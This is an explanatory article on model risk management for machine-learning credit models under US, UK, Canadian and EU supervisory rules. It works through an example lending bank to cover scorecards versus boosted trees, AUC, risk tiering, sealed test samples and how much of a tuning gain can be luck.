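# Building machine-learning models under model risk rules in banking and insurance

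## What supervisors ask of models, and how far the guidance binds

Model risk management is how a bank or insurer finds and limits the harm its own models can cause. A model here is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and work out how much capital to hold against losses. Insurers use them to price policies. A firm may base thousands of decisions a day on one model, so the public authorities that supervise these firms have long had views on how to build and check models.

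Supervisors wrote most of their guidance for models in general. It applies to a machine-learning model for lending in the same way as to a simple regression, but supervisors ask harder questions about the machine-learning model, mainly because it is more complex.

### The lending example

A hypothetical US bank with $80 billion of assets receives 100,000 personal loan applications a quarter and sorts them with a scorecard that uses 12 variables for each applicant. Its data scientists want to replace the scorecard with gradient-boosted trees that use 150.

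A scorecard is the older and simpler tool. Behind it there is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that an applicant will default through a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + b12·x12

The x's are the facts (income, years in the job, missed payments and so on), the b's are weights that a computer fits to past loans, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of default. The bank then converts the weights into points. If 20 points stand for a halving of the odds of default, an applicant loses 20 points for a recent missed payment that doubles those odds. A loan officer can add up the card by hand. The drawback of this simplicity is that each fact earns the same points whatever the other eleven are, unless the developer adds a term for a combination of facts.

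Gradient-boosted trees drop that restriction. A decision tree sorts applicants by a short run of yes-or-no questions (more than two credit cards? less than a year in the job?) and gives everyone in the same final group the same estimate. One small tree predicts badly. Boosting therefore adds up many of them. The computer starts from a single estimate for everybody, measures the error for each past borrower, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running estimate, and repeats:

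F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η·h_m(x)

F_m is the running estimate after m trees, on the same log-odds scale as the regression. The newest tree is h_m, and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.1 that limits the influence of each tree. A borrower who defaulted when the estimate was 5% leaves an error of 0.95, and one who repaid at the same estimate leaves an error of −0.05. The computer picks the next tree's questions to separate borrowers like these. After a few hundred rounds, the model may reflect, for example, that heavy card use is a worse sign in people new to their jobs, although no developer specified this. By then, nobody can add up the model's estimate by hand.

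The bank compares the two models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gave default probabilities of 20% and 8% to two people who defaulted, and 10%, 5% and 2% to three who repaid. Of the six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model ranks five correctly and gets only the pair of 8% and 10% wrong, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The bank's scorecard has an AUC of 0.74 and the boosted trees have 0.77, so the boosted trees rank three more of every 100 such pairs correctly.

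AUC measures order and nothing else. Double all five probabilities in the small example and the AUC stays at 5/6, though the bank would now expect twice as many defaults. US supervisors drew the same distinction in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), where discriminatory power is the yardstick for models that rank risks, and precision and accuracy are the yardsticks for models that forecast values. A lender that also sets interest rates from the estimates needs both. (The Federal Reserve is the US central bank. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

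### What can go wrong, and who is supposed to notice

Model risk is the chance of harm, mainly financial, from decisions that rest on a wrong or misused model. Errors can enter at any stage from design to code. At the lending bank, a programmer might mistakenly code a missing income as zero. A sound model can also do damage if the bank starts using the personal-loan model on car loans, or if borrowers change and nobody notices. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated misuse as seriously as error, and noted that banks use models outside their intended scope both on purpose and by accident.

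Supervisors divide the work of catching such things among several people. Under the *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, developers design, test and document the model, and users rely on its output for business decisions. An owner is accountable for the model's development and use. Validators give an unbiased opinion on whether the model is sound for a particular purpose, and they should have no part in building it and no stake in its approval. At the lending bank, the developers are the data scientists, the users are the managers of the personal-loan business, and the owner is probably the head of that business.

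Users make useful critics because they know the customers and complain when a model's results look odd. But the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users' complaints are one-sided, since few managers object to a result that favours them. A loan manager with a sales target, for example, will question a model that rejects good customers long before one that approves bad ones.

The US guidance centres on effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. In the 2011 version, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Even excellent statisticians have little incentive to find fault with a model if their bonuses depend on the head of lending, and their criticism achieves little if the head of lending can overrule them. As a test of influence, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested checking whether the bank can point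 to cases where validation led to a change in a model or its use.

Internal auditors check whether the bank's system for overseeing models works, rather than validating the models again. They look at whether the list of models is complete, whether validations happened on time, and whether the validators were competent and had the standing to report bad news. In 2011 the agencies added that auditors who do some validation work should not help audit the overall framework.

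### The pattern of 2011

The Federal Reserve sent the 2011 guidance to banks under a cover letter numbered SR 11-7, and that number became the common name for both documents. Earlier US texts, such as a 2000 OCC bulletin, had concentrated on validation. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), said the main change was a broader scope, as supervisors now wanted banks to control a model throughout its life.

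Its three parts were development, validation and governance. Development starts with a clear statement of purpose, followed by the choice of data and method and then testing, with each step recorded. Validators check whether the design makes sense (conceptual soundness), keep watching the model in use (ongoing monitoring), and compare its estimates with what then happened (outcomes analysis). Governance covers the board of directors' responsibility for the level of model risk, as well as policies, an inventory of models and documentation. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates and what its limits are.

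The Federal Reserve wanted all the banking organisations it supervised to apply the guidance "as appropriate", allowing for their size and complexity. A third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the text in 2017. Although the guidance was formally advice, it read more like a list of duties, with "should" in nearly every paragraph and a call for banks to review each model at least once a year.

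### What changed on 17 April 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as letter SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. Most of the earlier approach remains, and a developer who followed SR 11-7 would recognise the statement of purpose, the testing, the three elements of validation and the inventory.

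The agencies have narrowed the definition of a model. In 2011 they defined it as a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The new definition requires the method to be "complex", drops "mathematical", and excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, although in 2011 the agencies singled out home-made spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

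Both of the lending bank's models seem to fall within the guidance. The boosted trees plainly do, since the agencies apply their principles to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The scorecard is less clear, because adding up 12 rows of points is simple arithmetic and the guidance does not define "complex". But the points came from a logistic regression, and the design rests on statistical theory. A bank that removed its scorecards from its model inventory solely because they might not count as "complex" would be taking a risk.

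Size also matters more now. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with over $30 billion in total assets. It is also relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because their business goes beyond traditional community banking. The lending bank, with $80 billion in assets, is well above the threshold.

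The guidance on validators' independence has changed more subtly. The 2011 text set a general rule that the people who validate a model should not be those who develop or use it. Developers could do some of the validation, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional work. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies have dropped that rule and now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. They still call for effective challenge to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and for banks to manage the conflicting incentives of developers and validators. So a bank without a separate validation department could now defend having data scientists validate another team's models, though it would find it harder to justify letting them validate their own.

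The new guidance also drops the yearly review. The timing now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes and what data the bank has. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the older guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, along with an appendix on safety and compliance issues. A national bank replacing a scorecard now has general principles to work from rather than guidance specific to credit scoring.

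### How far the US text binds

The agencies state that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". This goes further than saying that guidance is not law, because much of bank supervision happens without a legal order. Examiners write up a weakness as a "matter requiring attention", and the bank fixes it. Under SR 26-2, departing from the guidance is not in itself a reason for such a write-up. It is unclear how much of this is new in law, because each agency already had the regulations it cites on the status of guidance.

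According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk.

That route has since narrowed. On 27 August 2026 two of the three agencies adopted a rule defining "unsafe or unsound practice", the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and likely, if it continues, to do material harm to the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Practices that have already done harm can also count. The term had no binding regulatory definition before, according to Crowell & Moring's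 *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

In its announcement, the OCC (2026) put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, which make up much of model risk management. If the lending bank replaced its scorecard with a new model but had only a thin validation report and no record of why it chose 150 variables, an examiner would probably struggle to call that unsafe on its own. The examiner would have a much stronger case if the model then approved bad loans for two years, nobody compared its estimates with the defaults, and the losses were large for a bank of that size, but the bank would already have made the loans.

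Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wanted regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

### Britain and Canada

British supervisors have kept a firmer tone. Their statement, known as SS1/23, has been in force since 17 May 2024 and consists of five principles, which the Prudential Regulation Authority presents as expectations:

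1. Identify the firm's models, keep an inventory and sort them into tiers by risk.
2. Govern them from the board down, with a named senior manager accountable for the framework.
3. Develop, implement and use them to set standards, with regular testing.
4. Validate them independently.
5. Have procedures for models that underperform, and an independent review of any adjustments to their output.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's five principles apply only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models, not to insurers. In those firms, the principles cover every model that informs a business decision, so a British lender with permission for its mortgage capital model would also apply them to its personal-loan scorecard. Each firm assesses itself against the principles at least once a year and shows the result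 to the supervisor on request. The Authority first proposed to include all banks, but narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled its definition of a smaller, simpler firm. It reminded the excluded banks that they must still manage model risk like any other risk.

British and American regulators have moved in opposite directions on the definition of a model. The British definition covers qualitative output, such as product recommendations to customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) kept this wider wording after respondents noted that it went beyond SR 11-7 and asked what the intention was. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based systems that materially affect decisions, even if those systems are not models.

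Canada's text is the broadest of the three, but it is not yet in force. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers, published *Guideline E-23* (2025) on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. That date still stood in July 2026, when Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that firms had under a year left. The 2017 version applied to deposit-takers. The new one also covers life insurers and property and casualty insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes machine learning. Firms must give each model a risk rating, which determines how much review, documentation and monitoring it gets. OSFI's *Backgrounder* makes clear that the guideline does not rule out any modelling approach, so a Canadian lender may use boosted trees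 or a scorecard.

### Where a firm needs permission, and where the law decides

Guidance leaves the decision to release a model with the firm, but a euro-area bank needs its supervisor's permission under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation before it can calculate its required capital from its own estimates of default. For the largest banks, that supervisor is the European Central Bank. Material changes also need approval. The requirement depends on how the model is used, so a bank can sort loan applications with boosted trees without this permission but needs it once the same trees' estimates feed the capital calculation.

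Statutes govern what a firm does to its customers, whatever method it uses. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a declined applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, and state insurance laws commonly forbid unfairly discriminatory rates. Neither duty depends on the firm's size or on what SR 26-2 counts as a model. A breach of either is a violation of law, and the footnote in SR 26-2 expressly leaves supervisors free to act on such violations.

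| Source of the duty | Who | What they must do | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US guidance) | Banks, chiefly above $30 billion in assets | Manage model risk in proportion to materiality | No criticism for non-compliance alone; action for unlawful or unsafe practice |
| SS1/23 (UK guidance) | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approved capital models | Apply five principles to all models; assess themselves yearly | Supervisory expectation |
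| Guideline E-23 (Canadian guidance) | All federally regulated institutions, from 1 May 2027 | Rate each model's risk and govern it accordingly | Supervisory expectation |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation (permission) | Banks that calculate capital with their own models | Obtain permission before use | Without permission, no use for capital |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (statute) | US lenders | Give declined applicants specific reasons | Force of law |
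| State insurance law (statute) | US insurers | Avoid unfairly discriminatory rates | Force of law |

So no US official has to approve the lending bank's boosted trees before the bank uses them on applicants. The bank must be able to explain its refusals from the first day, and it bears the losses if the model does not maintain its 0.77 in use. The agencies have largely returned to the bank the decision about how much checking to do beforehand on a model that will rank some 400,000 people a year.

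## Stating the purpose and setting the risk tier

The tier, or risk class, that the lending bank gives its new loan model will mostly determine how much the bank checks it. To set the tier, the bank writes down the model's purpose, decides whether it meets the definition of a model, enters it in the inventory and rates its risk.

### Writing down the purpose

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC say that good development usually starts with a clear statement of purpose, because it guides the later choices of data, method and tests. They leave its contents to the bank. In its Canadian guideline, OSFI wants the owner to set out the model's scope, how people will use the output, and the risk of that use. For machine learning, it suggests that owners also consider how explainable the model has to be and whether it could produce biased results. The Prudential Regulation Authority also asks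 for design objectives, meaning performance targets, such as discriminatory power for models that rate borrowers.

The lending bank might write that the model estimates the probability of default for people applying for unsecured personal loans, and that the bank will use the estimate to accept, decline or refer each application. The model is not for car loans or small-business loans, or for setting interest rates. It should rank applicants better than the current scorecard, which has an AUC of 0.74, and the bank must be able to give every declined applicant specific reasons.

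If the statement had no exclusions and gave the purpose only as "to improve credit decisions", the head of car lending could start using the model without breaking any rule. Because the statement excludes setting interest rates, validators should concentrate on how well the model ranks people. If the bank later wants to set rates with the model, it has to revise the statement and test whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

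### Deciding what goes in the inventory

Staff outside the modelling team often don't know whether a tool they use is a model. *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025), from the US banking association ProSight, gives three questions for deciding. Does the tool need assumptions that another person or bank might make differently? Do those assumptions affect how it combines the data? Could someone else start from the same data and reach a different answer? A depreciation calculation would not count as a model. The answer to all three questions is no, because accounting rules fix the method and every firm would get the same figure.

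The bank's old scorecard passes these tests easily because another lender could pick other variables, weight them differently and decline different people. ProSight wrote its framework under SR 11-7, and the new US definition of a model is narrower, but the result gives the bank one more reason to keep the scorecard in the inventory beside the boosted trees. ProSight adds that the concept makes something a model, wherever the bank runs it, so a model can be in a spreadsheet or on a sheet of paper.

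US supervisors now describe a model inventory as common industry practice and ask only that it contain enough information to understand the risks of models individually and together. Canada's OSFI says firms should record an identifier, a description, the risk rating, the owner, the developer, and whether the model was built or bought, for every model they identify. Models with more than negligible risk need eleven further entries, including approved uses, limitations, data sources, dependencies on other models and the next review date. British supervisors want firms to compare each model's intended use with its actual use, which could show, for example, that a car-loan team is using a model intended for personal loans.

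Model inventories vary widely in size. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks, found that some model risk teams managed 25 to 74 models, while one of the largest US banks had 2,500 to 4,999. RMA (2024), an association now part of ProSight, had earlier surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found a mean of 175, pulled upwards by the biggest banks. Inventories are also growing. In *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, Moody's survey of 79 model risk leaders in early 2026, all the banks reported growth over two years, and 9% of retail banks reported growth of more than 50%. Moody's sells inventory software, so it has an interest in that finding, but growth is unsurprising.

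### From exposure and purpose to a tier

A bank with 175 models can't examine each one as closely as its most dangerous, so it has to rank them. The Federal Reserve and OCC give it the concepts for this, which fit together as follows:

1. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio.
2. Purpose is a judgement about the importance of the model's task. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage the bank's financial risks generally count as riskier.
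3. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality.
4. Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
5. Overall model risk is the inherent risk seen in the context of materiality.

"Inherent risk" has no standard definition. OSFI uses "inherent" to cover both a model's vulnerabilities and its materiality, and ProSight treats financial exposure as one of the largest parts of inherent risk. Two banks can therefore give the same model different "inherent risk" ratings even if they agree about the model itself.

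The US agencies also provide no formula for turning these ideas into tiers. SR 11-7 gave no tiering method either, as the consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes in its comparison of the two texts. Banks have built their own tools, and Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian found in *Model risk tiering* that most are scorecards or decision trees, and that scorecards are more common. Banks set the cut-offs largely by judgement.

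Suppose the lending bank uses a scorecard of its own. It rates exposure, purpose and inherent risk from 1 to 3. Exposure is 1 if less than $500 million depends on the model, 3 if more than $5 billion does, and 2 in between. Purpose is 1 for background information, 2 for ordinary business decisions, and 3 for regulatory requirements or managing the financial risks of the whole bank. Materiality, M, is the higher of exposure and purpose. With inherent risk as I, the bank calculates:

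score = 2M + I

A score of 8 or 9 puts a model in Tier 1, the riskiest. Scores from 5 to 7 mean Tier 2, and 3 or 4 means Tier 3.

The bank has $3 billion of personal loans, so the boosted trees get 2 for exposure. The bank uses them for ordinary business decisions, so they also get 2 for purpose. Because they use 150 variables and nobody can work through the calculation by hand, they get 3 for inherent risk, for a total of 7.

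A much smaller model, a regression with eight variables, estimates how much the bank would lose on $400 million of equipment leases in a severe recession. The bank uses this estimate to decide how much capital to hold. The regression is easy to follow, but the bank's data include only one severe recession, so the model's inherent risk is 2.

| | Boosted-tree loan model | Lease model for capital |
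|---|---|---|
| Money that depends on it | $3 billion | $400 million |
| Exposure | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose | 2 | 3 |
| Materiality (the higher of the two) | 2 | 3 |
| Inherent risk | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 7 | 8 |
| Tier | 2 | 1 |

The lease model ranks higher although the loan model has more than seven times the exposure and is far more complex. This ranking depends on taking the higher of the exposure and purpose scores. If the bank added them, both models would get 4, and the lease book's small size would offset the importance of the model's purpose. The agencies write that a model can be highly material "either through model exposure or purpose", which favours taking the higher score.

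In practice, the industry also seems to give a lot of weight to a model's purpose. When ProSight (2026) surveyed banks shortly before SR 26-2 came out, 88% counted models that estimate expected credit losses in the accounts among their highest-risk models. 80% did the same for models used in asset and liability management, which covers risks such as a rise in interest rates.

The loan model's rating of 2 for purpose is the weak point in the example. Deciding who gets a loan is also a way of managing credit risk, and ProSight's framework lists credit decisions among the critical uses of models. OSFI would also have the bank consider the effect on customers. A validator could reasonably argue for a 3, which would raise materiality to 3 and the score to 9, and put the model in Tier 1. The same would happen if the loan book grew past $5 billion. Switching from the scorecard to boosted trees does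 not change the tier, because the old scorecard, with an inherent risk of 1 and a score of 5, was already in Tier 2.

British firms have to rate complexity separately from materiality. Seven respondents to the PRA's consultation called the tiering principle overly prescriptive and warned that the number of factors could make a firm's method too complex and hard to understand. *PS6/23* (2023) lets firms choose the factors that suit their models, but the PRA still expects some measure of complexity.

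### What the tier changes

The Federal Reserve and OCC tie the rigour of testing to complexity and materiality. Validation and monitoring should also reflect materiality, along with the nature of the model. They give no frequencies. OSFI wants the rating to determine who may approve a model and how soon the firm rates it again, as well as the amount of review, documentation and monitoring. The lending bank could turn that into a schedule like this:

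| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Out-of-time test, several challenger models, simulated recession | Out-of-time test, one challenger model | Out-of-time test |
| Full validation | Before use, then every 2 years | Before use, then every 3 years | Before use, then after material changes |
| Monitoring reports | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Approval | Model risk committee | Head of model risk | Head of the validation team |
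| New rating | Yearly | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |

If the validator wins the argument about purpose, the loan model moves up to Tier 1. Over the model's first six years in use, the bank would do three full revalidations instead of two and produce 72 monitoring reports instead of 24. Before launch, the data scientists would have to build more challenger models and test how the loan model performs in a recession, and a committee would have to find time to approve it. This extra work gives the head of personal loans a reason to prefer Tier 2.

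The invented schedule is close to common practice. About three in four banks in ProSight's 2026 survey fully validated Tier 1 models at least every two years, and more than 75% also gave those models a lighter review every year. In RMA's 2024 survey, just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years, and a similar share validated low-risk models every five years.

Some models need even less oversight than Tier 3 models. The US agencies accept that a bank may only need to identify a model it judges immaterial and monitor its performance and any conditions that could make it material. OSFI lets firms exempt models of negligible risk from most requirements if they approve and track the exemptions, and has told firms that only models carrying some risk need to be in the inventory. About 30% of the banks in ProSight's 2026 survey did not validate their lowest-risk models at all.

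Good controls are not a reason for a bank to move a model down a tier. OSFI wants firms to rate the risk before controls, and does not expect the risk that remains afterwards to drive oversight. Otherwise a bank could move the loan model out of Tier 1 because it is monitored monthly, then stop that monitoring because the model is no longer in Tier 1.

### How tiering fails

Under the British principles, the owner is accountable for putting the model in the correct tier. Owners know the model's use best, but they also bear much of the burden of a high rating. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore expects validators to reassess each tier independently and to check the information behind it. It also wants periodic reviews of the tiering method itself. A method can carry old mistakes forward because, as Kiritz and colleagues found, its calibration often depends on whether the firm has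 already sorted its models into tiers.

A tiering method helps only if staff apply it. On 20 and 22 October 2025, the PRA held two roundtables for chief risk officers, with 21 firms in total, to discuss machine learning under its model risk principles. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe firms whose tiering policies did not match the inventories they had submitted. For example, a policy might class every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity, while the inventory listed such models as low. The PRA did not say how many firms had done this. The error is worrying because anyone could find it by sorting the inventory by method and checking the complexity ratings.

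The PRA connected poor inventories to poorly developed risk appetites. A risk appetite is the board's statement of how much model risk the firm will accept, such as a limit on the number of Tier 1 models with overdue validations. A board that believes its machine-learning models are simple will set the wrong limits. The PRA suggested that firms settle their appetite before deploying such models and link it to the events that trigger a new validation. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, Gerken and Wallis (January 2026) told British banks' chief executives to prioritise fixing any shortcomings that supervisors had found in their model risk management.

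Even if a firm rates every model correctly, it can miss the risk the models create together, which supervisors call aggregate model risk. At the roundtables, the PRA warned that models of low materiality or complexity can together pose a much greater risk if a firm uses the same machine-learning technique across many portfolios or countries.

Suppose the lending bank has ten Tier 3 models, and each has a 5% chance in any year of a fault that costs $10 million. The average cost is $5 million a year. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing $50 million or more in one year is about 1 in 16,000. But if all ten models take applicants' incomes from the same data feed, and the faults come from that feed, the models fail together. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but the bank now has a 1 in 20 chance each year of losing $100 million.

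Each model looks exactly the same in both cases, so rating them one at a time will never reveal the difference. The bank needs an inventory that records which data, code and assumptions the models share. It could then give the income feed its own entry and put it in a higher tier than any of the ten models. This gets harder if the records are in several places, and 59% of the banks in ProSight's 2026 survey kept AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier. (Many of those systems are generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out.)

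*Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, an article on Risk.net's 44-bank study, reported the opposite problem: banks complained of spending scarce resources on validating models of limited importance. Banks have an interest in saying this because they pay for the work, but other surveys support them. More than half of the respondents in ProSight's 2026 survey reviewed even their lower tiers every 12 months. In RMA's 2024 survey, the average bank's models split almost evenly between high, moderate and low risk. At that split, a bank with 175 models would have about 58 in the top tier, or 29 full validations a year if it repeats them every two years. A top tier that holds a third of all models doesn't help validators much in deciding which to review first.

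The PRA and the banks could both be right. A bank may well rate a new machine-learning model too low while reviewing an old spreadsheet model every year out of habit, wasting time it could spend on the new model. Banks already have some of the evidence they need to fix this in their validators' recorded findings. If Tier 3 models produce serious findings as often as Tier 1 models do, the tiers do not reflect risk. If five annual reviews of the same Tier 3 model have found nothing and its use has not changed, an $80 billion US bank can now lengthen the interval between reviews without departing from the guidance.

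## Developing and documenting the model to a plan

Data scientists usually build a machine-learning model by repeated trial. They train a variant, score it on data they held back, change something and try again, and after a few hundred rounds they keep the variant with the best score. This is a good way to find a model, but the best score overstates how well the model performs, because the variant came first partly by luck. A bank that develops to a plan uses the same process, but before starting it writes down which data the developers may use and what result would be good enough, and it sets aside some loans that nobody looks at until the end.

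US supervisors do not require this. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC mention out-of-sample tests, which use other borrowers from the same period, and out-of-time tests, which use borrowers from a later period, but they leave the approach to the bank. Their 2011 guidance went further. It described testing as including "the purpose, design, and execution of test plans" and called for bank policies that promoted accuracy targets. Neither document limits how many model variants a team may try or how often it may look at the test data.

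Interviews suggest that developers in banks were already doing more than textbooks describe. Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 people at the Dutch bank ING for *AI Lifecycle Models Need to Be Revised* and found that standard descriptions of machine-learning projects overlooked five stages of their work: data collection, feasibility studies, documentation, model risk assessment and monitoring. The study covered only one bank and is several years old. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, some of them in finance, and concluded that success depended on fast experimentation, early testing and careful tracking of versions. Working to a plan helps with testing and version tracking but hinders fast experimentation.

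### Writing the plan

Suppose the lending bank approves 60,000 of its 100,000 applications each quarter, and 5% of the new borrowers default within a year. That gives it 3,000 defaults a quarter to learn from. Its plan might look like this:

| Item | What the bank writes down |
|---|---|
| Default | At least 90 days overdue within 12 months of taking out the loan |
| Development data | 720,000 personal loans made from January 2022 to December 2024 |
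| Exclusions | Loans to staff; confirmed fraud |
| Comparison sample | 60,000 of those loans, picked at random and kept out of training, for scoring variants |
| Sealed sample | 60,000 loans made from January to March 2025, opened once |
| Methods | Boosted trees, up to 200 variants; a refitted logistic regression as the challenger model |
| Pass mark | AUC on the sealed sample at least 0.02 above the current scorecard's, and at most 0.01 below the model's own score on the comparison sample |
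| Fair lending | Approval rates by group, before anyone opens the sealed sample |

The plan lists exclusions in advance because they are easy to invent later. A developer who finds that loans from spring 2022 are hard to predict can raise the AUC by calling that period unusual and excluding it. The plan sets the pass mark in advance for a similar reason. After six months of work, a team that hoped for a gain of 0.03 and got 0.012 will be tempted to call 0.012 worthwhile. The team may still change the plan, as long as it records the date and the reason.

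The sealed sample is the out-of-time test, which is valid only while nobody has learned anything from the sample. If the model fails, the data scientists cannot adjust it and test it on the same loans again. They need new loans, such as those from April to June 2025, and it takes a year to see which of those default. The bank could have its validators hold the outcomes, so that the data scientists have to request them and each request is recorded.

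The test has limits even if everyone follows the rules. People who borrowed in December 2024 and those who borrowed in January 2025 lived through almost the same year. Testing on the sealed sample will show whether the model has learned passing quirks of 2022, but not how it would perform in a recession that neither group went through.

### Checking the data and choosing variables

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC expected developers to show that their data suited the model, to identify and justify any proxies (stand-ins for data the bank lacks), and to analyse any ways the data did not represent the bank's portfolio. SR 26-2 reduces this to "a critical assessment of data quality, relevance, and inputs", which it gives as one example of what testing may include.

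Representativeness is a serious problem for lenders, because they only learn whether the people they approve repay. The bank has no outcomes for the 40,000 applicants it declined each quarter, yet the new model will score people like them. This also biases the comparison between the models. The bank used the old scorecard to decline the applicants it ranked worst, so scores vary less among the approved borrowers, and the scorecard's AUC of 0.74 probably understates how well it ranks applicants in general. This may explain some of the trees' advantage. The bank could buy credit bureau data on how declined applicants repaid other lenders, which would be a proxy as the 2011 guidance uses the term. It could also approve a small random share of the people it would normally decline, and accept the losses.

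The data scientists next choose the variables, cutting, say, 900 candidates to 150. The worst mistake at this stage is to include information the bank did not have when it made the decision. For instance, "number of calls to the customer" predicts default very well if the database also counts calls from the collections department. The AUC is then high in development, but the model performs badly on new applicants, whom nobody has called yet. A careful person can check 12 variables for this problem in an afternoon, but for 150 the team needs a table that gives each variable's source, when the bank learns its value, the share of missing values, and the reason for including it.

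The team also has to choose the variables using only the development data. If it picks the 150 that predict best across all its loans, including those from early 2025, it has used the sealed sample, even if nobody has calculated an AUC on it.

### Tuning, and how much of the gain is luck

Tuning means choosing the settings that the computer does not learn from the data. For boosted trees, these include the depth of each tree, the learning rate and the number of trees. Four depths, five learning rates and ten tree counts make 200 combinations, and the data scientists score all of them on the comparison sample.

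With 3,000 defaults in that sample, the standard error of an AUC near 0.77 is about 0.005. If the bank could draw the sample again and again, one model's score would typically move by about that much. Now suppose that all 200 variants are really equally good and that their errors are independent. Some will still score higher than others, and the expected score of the best is:

expected best score = true AUC + s·e(n)

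Here s is the standard error and e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 200 draws, e(n) is about 2.75, so the best variant looks about 0.014 (2.75 × 0.005) better than it is.

That is an upper bound. Real variants resemble each other, so a sample that happens to suit one tends to suit the rest. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the luck shrinks to s·√(1 − ρ)·e(n). It shrinks further if some variants really are better, because part of the winner's lead then comes from quality.

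| Variants compared | Luck of the best, independent errors | Luck of the best, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

The boosted trees beat the scorecard by 0.03. If the 0.77 had come straight from the comparison sample, in the worst case nearly half of that gain would be luck, and the true gain would be about 0.016, below the bank's pass mark of 0.02. A validator who saw only the winning score couldn't rule this out.

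The bank can use the sealed sample to check whether the improvement is real. Suppose the chosen variant scored 0.776 on the comparison sample and scores 0.770 on the sealed one, where the old scorecard scores 0.740. The drop of 0.006 is about what selection luck and ordinary sampling error would produce. Nobody chose the variant for its score on the sealed loans, so selection luck did not inflate the remaining gain of 0.03. Even if the two models' errors on the sealed sample were independent, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.007, and the gain is more than four times that. The improvement is therefore real, at least for the kind of people the bank was approving in early 2025.

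The number of defaults matters more than the number of variants. Going from 200 variants to 1,000 adds only about 0.002 to the gain that luck alone could produce. But for a smaller lender with 750 defaults in its comparison sample, the standard error would be 0.01, and the best of 200 variants could look 0.027 better by luck alone, which is nearly the whole gain in the example.

### Stability tests

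A good average result can hide poor performance in some cases. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked developers to find those cases, test the model on extreme inputs, and check the effect on any other models that use its output. They also warned that a single test is rarely enough.

The lending bank would naturally start by calculating the AUC separately for each quarter and for groups such as people with short credit histories. A model with an AUC of 0.77 overall might have only 0.68 for people with short histories, and the bank may want to refer those applicants to a loan officer.

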